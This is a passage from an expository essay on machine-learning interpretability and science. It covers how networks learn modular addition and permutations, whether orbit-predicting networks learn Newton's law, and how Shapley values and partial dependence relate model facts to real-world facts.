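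A network's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others, largely determined which algorithm the network learned. Attention makes it easy to multiply two inputs together, which the clock algorithm requires. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute, and it was more common when the researchers weakened attention. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers on clean circles. Complete knowledge of modular addition would not have been enough to determine which of these algorithms a given network used.

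In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later concluded that the clock and pizza designs learn the same algorithm, and that true clocks don't arise in practice. They downloaded one of the original clock networks and found that its first layer of neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in the same filled-in disc as a pizza network. They found a different arrangement in networks that receive the two numbers side by side. These networks keep the two positions on the circle separate, which produces the surface of a doughnut, or torus.

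*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) suggests that all these networks follow one general strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of likely numbers, and together the circles leave only one.

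The tests for telling these algorithms apart are less decisive than they look. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that each formula can explain 81% of the variation in the other's scores, so a good fit proves little. The scores from that study's networks hardly depended on the gap between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues would take this as the mark of a clock, but the torus networks behave the same way, so the result doesn't show that true clocks exist. Part of the disagreement is about how much two computations must have in common to count as one algorithm. Sullivan's two programs for calculating factorials raise the same question, and learning more about addition couldn't settle it.

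### Experts who disagree

Mathematicians understand permutations, the ways of rearranging a set of objects, about as well as they understand addition. A network can learn to take two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards and output the result of doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that such networks store each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiply the matrices.

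Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks in the same way and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that one neuron took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a family of shuffles, which mathematicians call a coset. One coset, for example, contains every shuffle that puts card 5 in first place. Cosets come from subgroups, which are sets of shuffles where doing any two in a row gives another shuffle in the set. There are only 156 subgroups, so a computer could compare every neuron with every subgroup. Nearly all the neurons matched one to some degree. On this account, the network computes which cosets the answer belongs to and never multiplies matrices.

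Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted their own coset account just as well. Their best evidence for the coset account came from changing the network. Its neurons turn negative numbers into zero, which throws away useful information if the coset account is right. When the researchers made the neurons turn negative numbers into positive ones instead, the network's error fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

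Then Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed and that partly reconciles their accounts. They also proposed a stricter test, which is that a computer should be able to use a good explanation to prove, without trying every input, that the network is accurate. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in a third of the time it would take to try every input. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

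All three groups knew the relevant mathematics. It gave them good ideas about what the network might be doing, but they needed experiments on the network to choose between those ideas.

Knowledge of a subject can suggest the wrong idea of how a model works. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. Because the model represents the months in a circle, one might have expected it to go round a 12-month clock instead. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14.

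The model uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Their activity repeats every 2, 5 or 10 steps, among other intervals, which suits the decimal system and not the calendar. Knowing how people write numbers helps more in recognising this than knowing about months. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), an earlier study of how such models represent numbers, likewise looked for a pattern that repeats every 100 steps partly because people count in tens. Understanding a network may therefore require knowledge of a different subject from the one it answers questions about.

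### Features that match no human concept

In all these cases, somebody could make sense of the network because they already had the right concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, considers what happens when nobody has the concept. A functional concept proxy is a structure inside a network that gives it abilities like those a concept gives a person. Physicists could discover that their collision-sorting network relied on a particle's mass because they already had the concept of mass.

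The second half of Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that tapped out the answers to sums by watching people's faces and posture. A network that recognises pneumonia by the hospital's metal marker works similarly. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it detects something real that people can't recognise. A researcher who found the relevant neurons might find them unintelligible and move on. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, reviews methods for finding concepts inside networks and judges that our ability to identify them is "severely limited".

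The best evidence that such features exist comes from adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures of one kind of thing, such as dogs, until a trained network classified them as another, such as frogs. They labelled these pictures "frog", although people would still see dogs, and did the same for all ten categories in a standard set of small photographs. Then they trained a new network on only these pictures. A person who learned from them would conclude that frogs look like dogs, but the new network correctly classified about 44% of unaltered photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of frogs.

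Ilyas and colleagues had shown that useful invisible features exist, but these features don't necessarily explain every mistake. Preetum Nakkiran replied that it is possible to make adversarial examples that fool one network but that a new network learns nothing useful from, so some adversarial examples only exploit a network's faults.

These features may not tell us anything about frogs. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that they might be artefacts, meaning patterns that come from how a system processes its input. An artefact can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light, even though the scene contained no coloured rings. Similarly, cameras or file compression might leave a faint texture in many pictures of frogs. The texture would be a real pattern in the data but not a property of frogs.

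We can't yet tell from the experiments which of these features are artefacts and which reflect unfamiliar facts about the world. It would help to test whether a feature still predicts well with other cameras, in other places and for networks of other designs. A feature that failed would probably be an artefact, but one that passed would be worth studying further even if nobody could name it. Biologists face the same question when a feature of a protein model matches nothing they know.

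A feature with no name today may get one later, as the slope of a knot did after mathematicians used a network to find the three measurements behind it. But the slope depends on only three measurements, which people had already chosen and named. If a feature depended on thousands of pixels in no pattern that people can describe, researchers could know exactly what it does inside the network and how well it predicts without being able to say what it is.

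### Why networks generalise

The experiment with shuffled image labels suggests that a general theory of why networks work cannot entirely ignore the phenomena they model. Similar networks did well on new images only when the labels were real. The relevant difference was in the data, so a theory that covers only a network's design and training method could not explain the result.

Modular addition shows why the data matter. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights towards zero. Without this or a similar constraint, their networks memorised the training pairs and never generalised. With it, the trigonometric algorithm developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The algorithm could answer every pair using smaller weights than memorising required, so weight decay then removed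 the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. But a solution with smaller weights was available only because addition has a regular structure. If the researchers had filled in the 12,769 answers at random, the same training would have given the network no general rule to learn.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers are now developing a theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. The theory's four ingredients are the network's architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. Researchers can inspect and measure all four, so Simon and colleagues say the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. By Humphreys's definition, that complexity would itself make learning opaque, since it keeps people from knowing which elements matter.

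As evidence of progress, they point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, to simple laws such as those relating a network's error to its size, and to behaviour that recurs in very different networks. They are less confident about the data, which "have defied simple characterization".

One of the solvable cases shows how such a theory depends on the data. A deep linear network has several layers but leaves out the step that turns negative numbers into zero. About a decade ago, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how these networks learn. In the simplest version, a network learns each pattern linking its inputs to its outputs separately. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is the pattern's strength in the data, so a pattern twice as strong takes about half as long. Changing only the data would therefore change what the network learns first.

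Learning mechanics requires knowing the statistics of the data, which is much less than understanding the phenomenon. A theorist can measure how strongly sea temperature and rainfall are correlated without knowing why warm water strengthens storms. The theory deals mainly with averages, such as a network's typical error. Simon and colleagues leave the inner workings of particular networks to interpretability research, and compare the two fields to physics and biology. A complete theory of this kind might predict how much data a weather network needs, but it would not identify which neuron responds to cold fronts.

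Understanding the network also would not guarantee that it will keep working, because that depends on whether future weather resembles the training data. The weather networks did badly on record-breaking heat, and it takes a climate scientist's knowledge of the atmosphere to judge whether the coming decades will bring more of it.

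## Does an accurate network contain the law behind its data?

Studying a network can reveal the mechanism behind its data only if the network has learned that mechanism. Accurate predictions don't show that it has. Planetary orbits are a good test case, because physicists know the law that produces them and can compare it with what a network has learned.

### Kepler and Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse. The Sun is not at the centre but at a focus, one of two special points on the ellipse's long axis. In modern notation, the planet's distance from the Sun is

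r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ),

where a is half the length of the ellipse, e measures how stretched it is, and θ is the planet's angle from its closest point to the Sun. Kepler also found a rule for how a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun, and another for the time T that it takes to go round. If T is in years and a is in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, then T² = a³. With these rules, an astronomer can work out where a planet will be years from now.

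Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force. Two bodies with masses M and m, at a distance r, attract each other with the force

F = GMm / r²,

where G is a constant. By Newton's second law of motion, a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so the Sun accelerates a planet by GM/r² and the planet's own mass cancels out. Anyone who knows a planet's position and velocity can use this to calculate its path step by step, and the path is Kepler's ellipse.

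The two accounts therefore predict the same orbit around the Sun, apart from the small effects of the planets on each other. Their predictions differ for other stars. Suppose a planet circles a star with twice the Sun's mass, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Kepler's rule doesn't include the star's mass, so it gives a period of one year. Newton's law gives T = 2π√(r³/GM) for a circular orbit, so doubling M divides the period by √2, to about 0.71 years.

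### One orbit, two laws

Predicting a motion perfectly may not be enough to identify its law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare Newton's inverse-square force with one that grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. They choose units in which both forces accelerate an object at radius 1 by the same amount. An object that starts there with the right sideways speed moves in the same circle under either law. Yuan and Liu prove that no amount of data about this circle can determine which law produced it, however large the model.

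A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If someone holds the object still at radius 2 and lets go, the spring-like force accelerates it eight times as much as the inverse-square force does. In Yuan and Liu's example, the instrument that measures the radius is rather imprecise. By their formula, a researcher who picked the law whose prediction was closer to the measurement would be wrong about 25% of the time after one release, but about 1.5% of the time after averaging ten releases.

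Elliptical orbits are more informative about the force law than circular ones. A spring-like force also produces ellipses, but with the Sun at the centre instead of at a focus. Data on many elliptical orbits can therefore rule that force out, though a network trained on this data might still predict the orbits without learning the inverse-square law.

### A network that recovered Newton's law

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on NASA data about the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data gave their positions and velocities every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013, but not their masses. The researchers used the first 30 years for training and the last three for testing.

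They used a graph network, which represents objects as points and the relations between them as links. It calculates accelerations in four steps:

1. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes their relative position and an adjustable number for each body, and outputs an arrow.
2. The arrow acts on one body, and its exact opposite acts on the other.
3. The program adds up all the arrows acting on each body.
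4. It divides the total by the body's adjustable number to get the acceleration.

Training jointly adjusted the small network and the numbers assigned to the bodies until the predicted accelerations matched the data. The simulated orbits then followed the real ones for several months before drifting away.

To find out what the small network had learned, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program combines variables, constants and operations such as multiplication into candidate formulas, and prefers a longer formula only if it fits enough better to justify the extra length. Lemos and colleagues gave it 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the best score was

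force = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation, with the direction of the force included.

Searching for a formula directly in the orbits would have taken far longer. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula derived from it and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became more accurate. The formula should also work for galaxies, whereas the network is reliable only for inputs like those in its training data.

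Beisbart called this network a case of "explanation in, explanation out". Reversing the arrow in step 2 applies Newton's third law, and dividing by the body's number in step 4 applies the second. These steps are the reason for calling the arrows forces and the numbers masses. Beisbart adds that symbolic regression showed only that certain values in the network matched Newtonian forces, and that people had to interpret them as forces.

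Lemos and colleagues agree that they relied on Newton's laws of motion, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without assuming something. They supplied the general form of the explanation, but they did not tell the network that gravity weakens with the square of the distance or depends on the product of the two masses. The law of gravitation came from the data, and the small network could instead have learned a force that grew with distance.

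### Training without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on orbits without building in any mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star half to five times the Sun's mass. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and treated each bin as a token, the unit that a language model reads and writes. The network, a transformer with 109 million weights, learned to predict the next token from 20 billion tokens of training data.

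The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics by examining its inductive bias, the kinds of function a learner tends to settle on when several fit the data. A physicist who knew a few of the forces in a new solar system would use Newton's law to fill in the rest. The researchers' inductive bias probe retrains a network on a few examples of a new task and checks how it fills in the rest.

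The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler case that they also studied. A walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay put, but can't go past either end. A network reads a list of moves and predicts the next one. The walker's position is the state, and many different lists lead to the same position. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, retrain the network on 100 labelled lists, and look at the labels it gives to other lists. They repeat this 100 times with new labels and calculate two scores:

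R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here x and x′ are two lists of moves, φ(x) is the position that x leads to, m(x) is the label that the retrained network gives x, and P is a probability over pairs of lists and sets of labels. R-IB measures whether the network gives the same label to lists that lead to the same position. D-IB measures whether it gives different labels to lists that lead to different positions. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every list the same label would meet the first condition without distinguishing any positions. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 means the network's labels are uninformative and 1 is perfect.

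The transformer always predicted a legal move for the walker but scored only 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older design that reads a list one item at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The state here is the whole board. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 for respecting the state and 0.62 for distinguishing states. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network doesn't have to tell these boards apart to predict a legal move. The transformer was worse at distinguishing such boards (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When the researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong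 but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

A network can score low and still have learned something about the board. A transformer not trained on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84, as well as or better than one trained on them. But when the researchers trained both to predict which player had more discs, the one already trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

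### Five laws of gravity

The planets' state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers retrained the orbit network on simple functions of this state and compared it with an "oracle", a small model given the true state as input. The network filled in the missing values very differently from the oracle. It often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

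They also tested the network on gravity directly, by retraining it on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system. It predicted the rest poorly. For a larger test, they retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, including two values from each system in the test. Those two values mattered because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which its orbit doesn't reveal. Symbolic regression on five samples of the network's predictions then gave five different laws, in which m₁ and m₂ are the masses:

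- (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)
- cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
- cos(cos(e^m₂))

Three of these don't contain the distance r. The same search found Newton's law all five times when the researchers applied it to an oracle's predictions, so the search didn't cause the errors.

Vafa and colleagues read too much into the formulas when they conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. Each sample, which they call a "galaxy", was a random selection of 1,000 predictions by the same retrained network on the same test data. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returns a different poor fit each time. Either way, the retrained network did not follow Newton's law.

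Three leading language models of 2025 also did badly on a small version of this test. The researchers gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked it to fill in the rest. These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so a network that can state a law does not always apply it.

Networks that control machines can also succeed without an accurate model of them. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied networks that learn to predict how their own internal picture of a situation will change after each action. The tasks were simple, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Some networks that worked from images performed well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one design, the parts of the network that had learned to estimate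 rewards and choose actions made up for the bad predictions. When the researchers removed those parts and planned with the predictions alone, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

### Did retraining erase the law?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the inductive bias probe can damage what it is meant to measure, because it retrains the network and so changes its weights. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the retrained network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

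Some researchers recommend leaving the network unchanged and using a linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum. A linear probe of the orbit network recovered the inverse-square pattern, with a correlation above 0.90 on systems outside the range of the training data. When the network was retrained instead, the correlation was about 0.05. Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. On simulated supernovae, retrained networks estimated the energy fairly well even though the original networks had predicted the explosions badly.

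This is good evidence that failing the force test doesn't mean the network lacks information about gravity. But a successful probe doesn't show that the network used that information to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what a network relies on when it learns something new, and that may well be a poor substitute for the law of gravity even if the force is easy to read from the network's activity.

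### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to particular design choices, including the use of 7,000 bins. Each bin starts out as a random list of numbers, so the network initially has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of the trained network's numbers that best recovered each bin's true location. Its R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. A force that depends on distance is hard to calculate from such inaccurate locations. The network's later layers may have corrected some of the error, since the network predicted orbits so well. In smaller experiments, the recovered locations became more accurate with more training data and, above all, with fewer bins.

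The researchers then gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. When a network used its own predictions as input, small errors now built up, and the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training made the networks less sensitive to such errors. They then predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, but they still did not learn Newton's law.

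What made the difference was the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. A short calculation shows why this matters. If Δt is the time between positions, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

The current and previous positions give the planet's speed and direction. The only other thing a network needs to predict the next position is the acceleration, which gravity determines, so a network given only two positions has to compute something like the force. If it is given a hundred, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

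Liu and colleagues tested this with linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse. The table gives each probe's R².

| Past positions available | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with two positions is called Newtonian and the network with a hundred is called Keplerian. They differ in degree, since an R² of 0.9 means each network also contained a fair amount of information about the other description.

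The Newtonian network learned only part of Newton's law. The star in these simulations always had the same mass, so the training data contained nothing about how the force depends on mass. The network could not have predicted that a planet would orbit a star of twice the mass in 0.71 years.

The Keplerian network also predicted orbits better, probably because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to small errors. A researcher who trained both networks and kept the more accurate one would have thrown away the one that calculated forces. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's laws need only a planet's present position and velocity. They regard it as a modest assumption that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history. This is much weaker than assuming Newton's laws, but somebody who knew nothing about mechanics would have had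 no particular reason to choose a short context over a longer one that predicted better.

### What a perfect account of the network would reveal

Researchers who completely understood the Keplerian network would learn that it fits an ellipse to past positions and follows it round, but not that the Sun attracts the planets, because the network can make its predictions without that fact. Oh and Jin argued that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly reliable network might not describe how nature works, and the Keplerian network illustrates this risk.

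Understanding this network could still help someone discover the law. A planet that moves in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre by 4π²r/T². Kepler's rule is that T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, which is 1/r². Anyone who knows Kepler's rule and how to calculate acceleration can work out that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. If Kepler's rule had first been found in a network, that would have been a major contribution to physics, but a person would have had to supply the idea of force.

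A network can contain the law behind its data. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network trained on simulated orbits. Its internal activity contained patterns that repeated at different rates. Under Kepler's third law, the number of orbits a planet completes in a given time is proportional to a^(−1.5), where a is the semi-major axis of its orbit. The patterns in the network gave an exponent of −1.4991. As with the networks that learned modular addition, the researchers could recognise the rule because they already knew it.

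Symbolic regression can turn a pattern into a formula, but *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) notes that it works best when researchers already have the relevant variables and know that the search includes formulas of the right form. A program given distances and masses may find Newton's law of gravitation, but one given the brightness of every pixel in a photograph of the night sky first has to find the planets.

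### Building mechanisms in

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude that researchers should not expect to extract mechanisms from a network that learned only to predict. They write that "interpretability research is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They cite the orbit network, and mixed results from networks trained on biological data, as evidence that the problem is often what networks learn rather than the methods for studying them.

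They propose what they call mechanistic world models, which would learn three things together. Variables describe the state of a system, as position and mass do. Mechanisms are reusable rules for how certain kinds of variable affect others. Structure specifies which mechanisms apply to which variables in a given system. Gravity, for example, would be a mechanism that takes two masses and the distance between them, and the same mechanism would apply to the Sun and the Earth or to Jupiter and one of its moons. In outline, training would minimise

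complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for failing to reuse mechanisms + prediction error across all the systems.

Ordinary training mainly penalises prediction error. The other two terms could matter for orbits. Kepler's rule needs one constant for planets around the Sun and another for moons around Jupiter, because the Sun and Jupiter have different masses. Newton's law covers both with one constant, G. Requiring a model to account for many such systems with few mechanisms could therefore favour Newton's law, even if separate ellipses predicted each system equally well.

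No existing system does all this. Posner and colleagues say that current methods mostly learn variables, mechanisms or structure separately, and that many work only in simple simulated worlds. They also accept that networks trained only to predict might develop some of these properties if they became large enough.

One objection is that building mechanisms into a model requires some of the knowledge that scientists are looking for. How serious this is depends on what they build in. Lemos and colleagues supplied two of Newton's laws, so their method can find an unknown force only where those laws hold. Posner and colleagues would supply little more than a preference for simple, reusable rules, which could apply in almost any field. But they also suggest starting some models with mechanisms that scientists already know. That would be sensible in a well-understood field, but finding those mechanisms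 in the trained model would not be a discovery.

A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong law. In Yuan and Liu's example of the circular orbit, the spring-like force has the simpler formula, so a model that preferred simple rules would choose it over gravity. More recordings of the same circle would not correct the mistake, but releasing the object from rest would. Posner and colleagues therefore want their models to choose experiments as well as learn from data, though they say researchers have done little work on this so far.

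## When is a fact about the model also a fact about the world?

A network can predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse without learning the law of gravity. Planets do move in ellipses, so scientists can learn something true from a network that does not contain the mechanism behind its data. But it is hard to tell which facts about a network are also facts about the phenomenon it models.

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many disputes about interpretability methods come from confusing model audit with scientific inference. A model audit studies the model itself, for example to find faults or to check that it meets legal standards. Scientific inference uses a model to draw conclusions about the phenomenon. An auditor already has correct answers or rules to check the model against, whereas a scientist hopes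 to get the answers from the model.

Scientists should audit a model before they trust it, but what they learn about the model may not be true of the world. For example, an auditor might test how a bank's credit model handles a 20-year-old who has had a mortgage for 30 years. The result could reveal a fault in the model, but it would not teach the auditor anything about real borrowers, because no such borrower exists.

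### Single weights and whole models

In many traditional models, such as Newton's law of gravitation, each part stands for something in the world, so a physicist who fits the law to a planet's orbit can learn the mass of the Sun. Freiesleben and colleagues call such models elementwise representational.

Their main example is a simple model of school grades. An imaginary researcher, Laura, wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills, and uses real records from two schools in Portugal, where grades run from 0 to 20. She fits a straight line:

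predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77x

Here x is the number of points by which a student's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average of 12.55. The first number in the formula means that a student with an average grade in Portuguese should get about 10.46 in maths, and the second means that each extra point in Portuguese goes with about 0.77 of an extra point in maths. The 95% confidence interval for the second number, a range that allows for the luck of which students were in the sample, runs from 0.63 to 0.91. These readings depend on Laura's assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

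Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on everything in the records, including absences, study time and the parents' education. The average squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from about four points to about three. The improvement doesn't show that the straight line was wrong, because the network also had much more information about each student.

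The network's parts don't stand for anything about students. A large weight may raise or lower the predicted grade, depending on the other weights. Laura chose three layers because such networks predict well, so the layers don't correspond to three stages in learning maths.

Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that closer study would reveal a meaning for each part of a model. They cite a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees, and call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise". This view now looks too pessimistic about groups of neurons, since researchers have changed a language model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing its features for Texas. But most single weights still have no meaning of their own.

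They instead treat the network as holistically representational, which means that only the whole network represents anything. What it represents depends on how researchers trained it. Suppose three students have identical records but got 4, 10 and 13 in maths. A network has to predict the same grade for all three, and the mean, 9, gives the smallest squared error. If training penalised the absolute size of the errors instead of their squares, the best prediction would be the median, 10.

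With unlimited data and perfect training, a network that minimises squared error would therefore output the average maths grade of all students with a given record. Statisticians call this the conditional expectation and write it E[Y | X], where Y is the maths grade and X is the rest of the record. This average is a fact about students, since it would be the same if nobody had ever built a network. A real network approximates it, which is why studying the network can tell us about students.

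### Dividing credit between two features

Whether a statement about a network is also true of the world can depend on a small choice in an interpretability method, as Shapley values show. In game theory, Shapley values divide a prize among players who won it together. Researchers use them to divide a model's output among its input features. They reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected output changes at each step, and average each feature's changes over every possible order.

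A model has two inputs, a person's waist measurement x₁ and their body mass index x₂. Both are standardised, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, so the best guess of one is 0.8 times the other. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. How much credit should each feature get for the output when x₁ = x₂ = 1?

The answer depends on what output to expect from someone who reveals only their body mass index. Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal ones, fill in the missing waist measurement from the whole population, whose average is 0. Conditional Shapley values fill it in from people who have the same body mass index, whose average is 0.8. Nothing else differs:

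| Features revealed | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. In each line below, the change when x₁ comes first is on the left:

- Interventional value of x₁: ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1
- Interventional value of x₂: ½[(1 − 1) + (0 − 0)] = 0
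- Conditional value of x₁: ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6
- Conditional value of x₂: ½[(1 − 1) + (0.8 − 0)] = 0.4

The interventional values measure how the output changes when someone enters a different number. Changing the body mass index does not change the output, so it gets no credit. The conditional values measure how learning a number changes what we expect the output to be. A high body mass index makes a high output more likely because it usually goes with a large waist, so it gets some credit even though the model never uses it.

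Researchers have argued for years about which version is correct. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional one tests a model on combinations of features that never occur.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of the top features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. As with the diabetes tree, this shows how to change the model's output but doesn't show how an applicant could become more likely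 to repay.

In their other example, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, but simulated the response to a drug by adding up 40 of the genes and some random noise. This let them check how many of the 40 genes each ranking found, and the conditional ranking found more. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be among the 40. Conditional values give some credit to the dropped genes too.

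Conditional values are therefore better for drawing up a list of genes to test. They don't show which genes produce the response, since a gene that is only correlated with one of the 40 also gets credit. Calling them "true to the data" is slightly too generous, because both versions divide up the model's output, not the patients' actual responses. A conditional value describes the world only to the extent that the model is close to the conditional expectation.

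Newer statistical work has the same limitation. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) provides confidence intervals for interventional values and leaves the conditional case open. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides them for a conditional measure of each feature's overall importance. In a simulation with 500 data points and independent features, which is the easy case, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91 to 96% of the time. Gnasso's formula uses the features and the model's predictions but not the outcomes, so a narrow interval could precisely measure a feature's importance to a model that predicts the outcomes poorly.

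### From a question to an answer

Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting from a question about the phenomenon and working back to the model. Laura's question about grades takes five steps:

1. **State the question formally.** Laura asks for the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade, which is E[Y | Xₚ], where Xₚ is the Portuguese grade.
2. **Check that a perfect model could answer it.** A perfect network would output E[Y | X], the average for students with a given full record. Averaging these outputs over all the students with the same Portuguese grade gives the answer.
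3. **Turn this into a method for real models.** Laura applies the same averaging to her own network. A small error in the network causes only a small error in the average, so a good network gives nearly the right answer.
4. **Estimate the answer from the data.** Laura groups the students by Portuguese grade and averages the network's predictions in each group.
5. **Work out how far off the answer might be.**

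The second step relies on a rule of probability:

E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ E[Y | X] | Xₚ ]

Suppose half the students with 12 in Portuguese have records that go with an average maths grade of 9, and the other half have records that go with an average of 13. The average for the whole group is then 11. To use the rule, Laura needs to know how common each kind of record is among students with that Portuguese grade, and she estimates this from her data.

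Plotting the averages against the Portuguese grade gives a conditional partial dependence plot. To find the value of an ordinary partial dependence plot at a grade of 5, Laura would instead change every student's Portuguese grade to 5, leave the rest of their records alone, and average the predictions. Some of the altered records would combine excellent study habits with a terrible grade, and there may be hardly any students like that. An auditor might want to know how the network treats such records, but Laura wants to know about real students.

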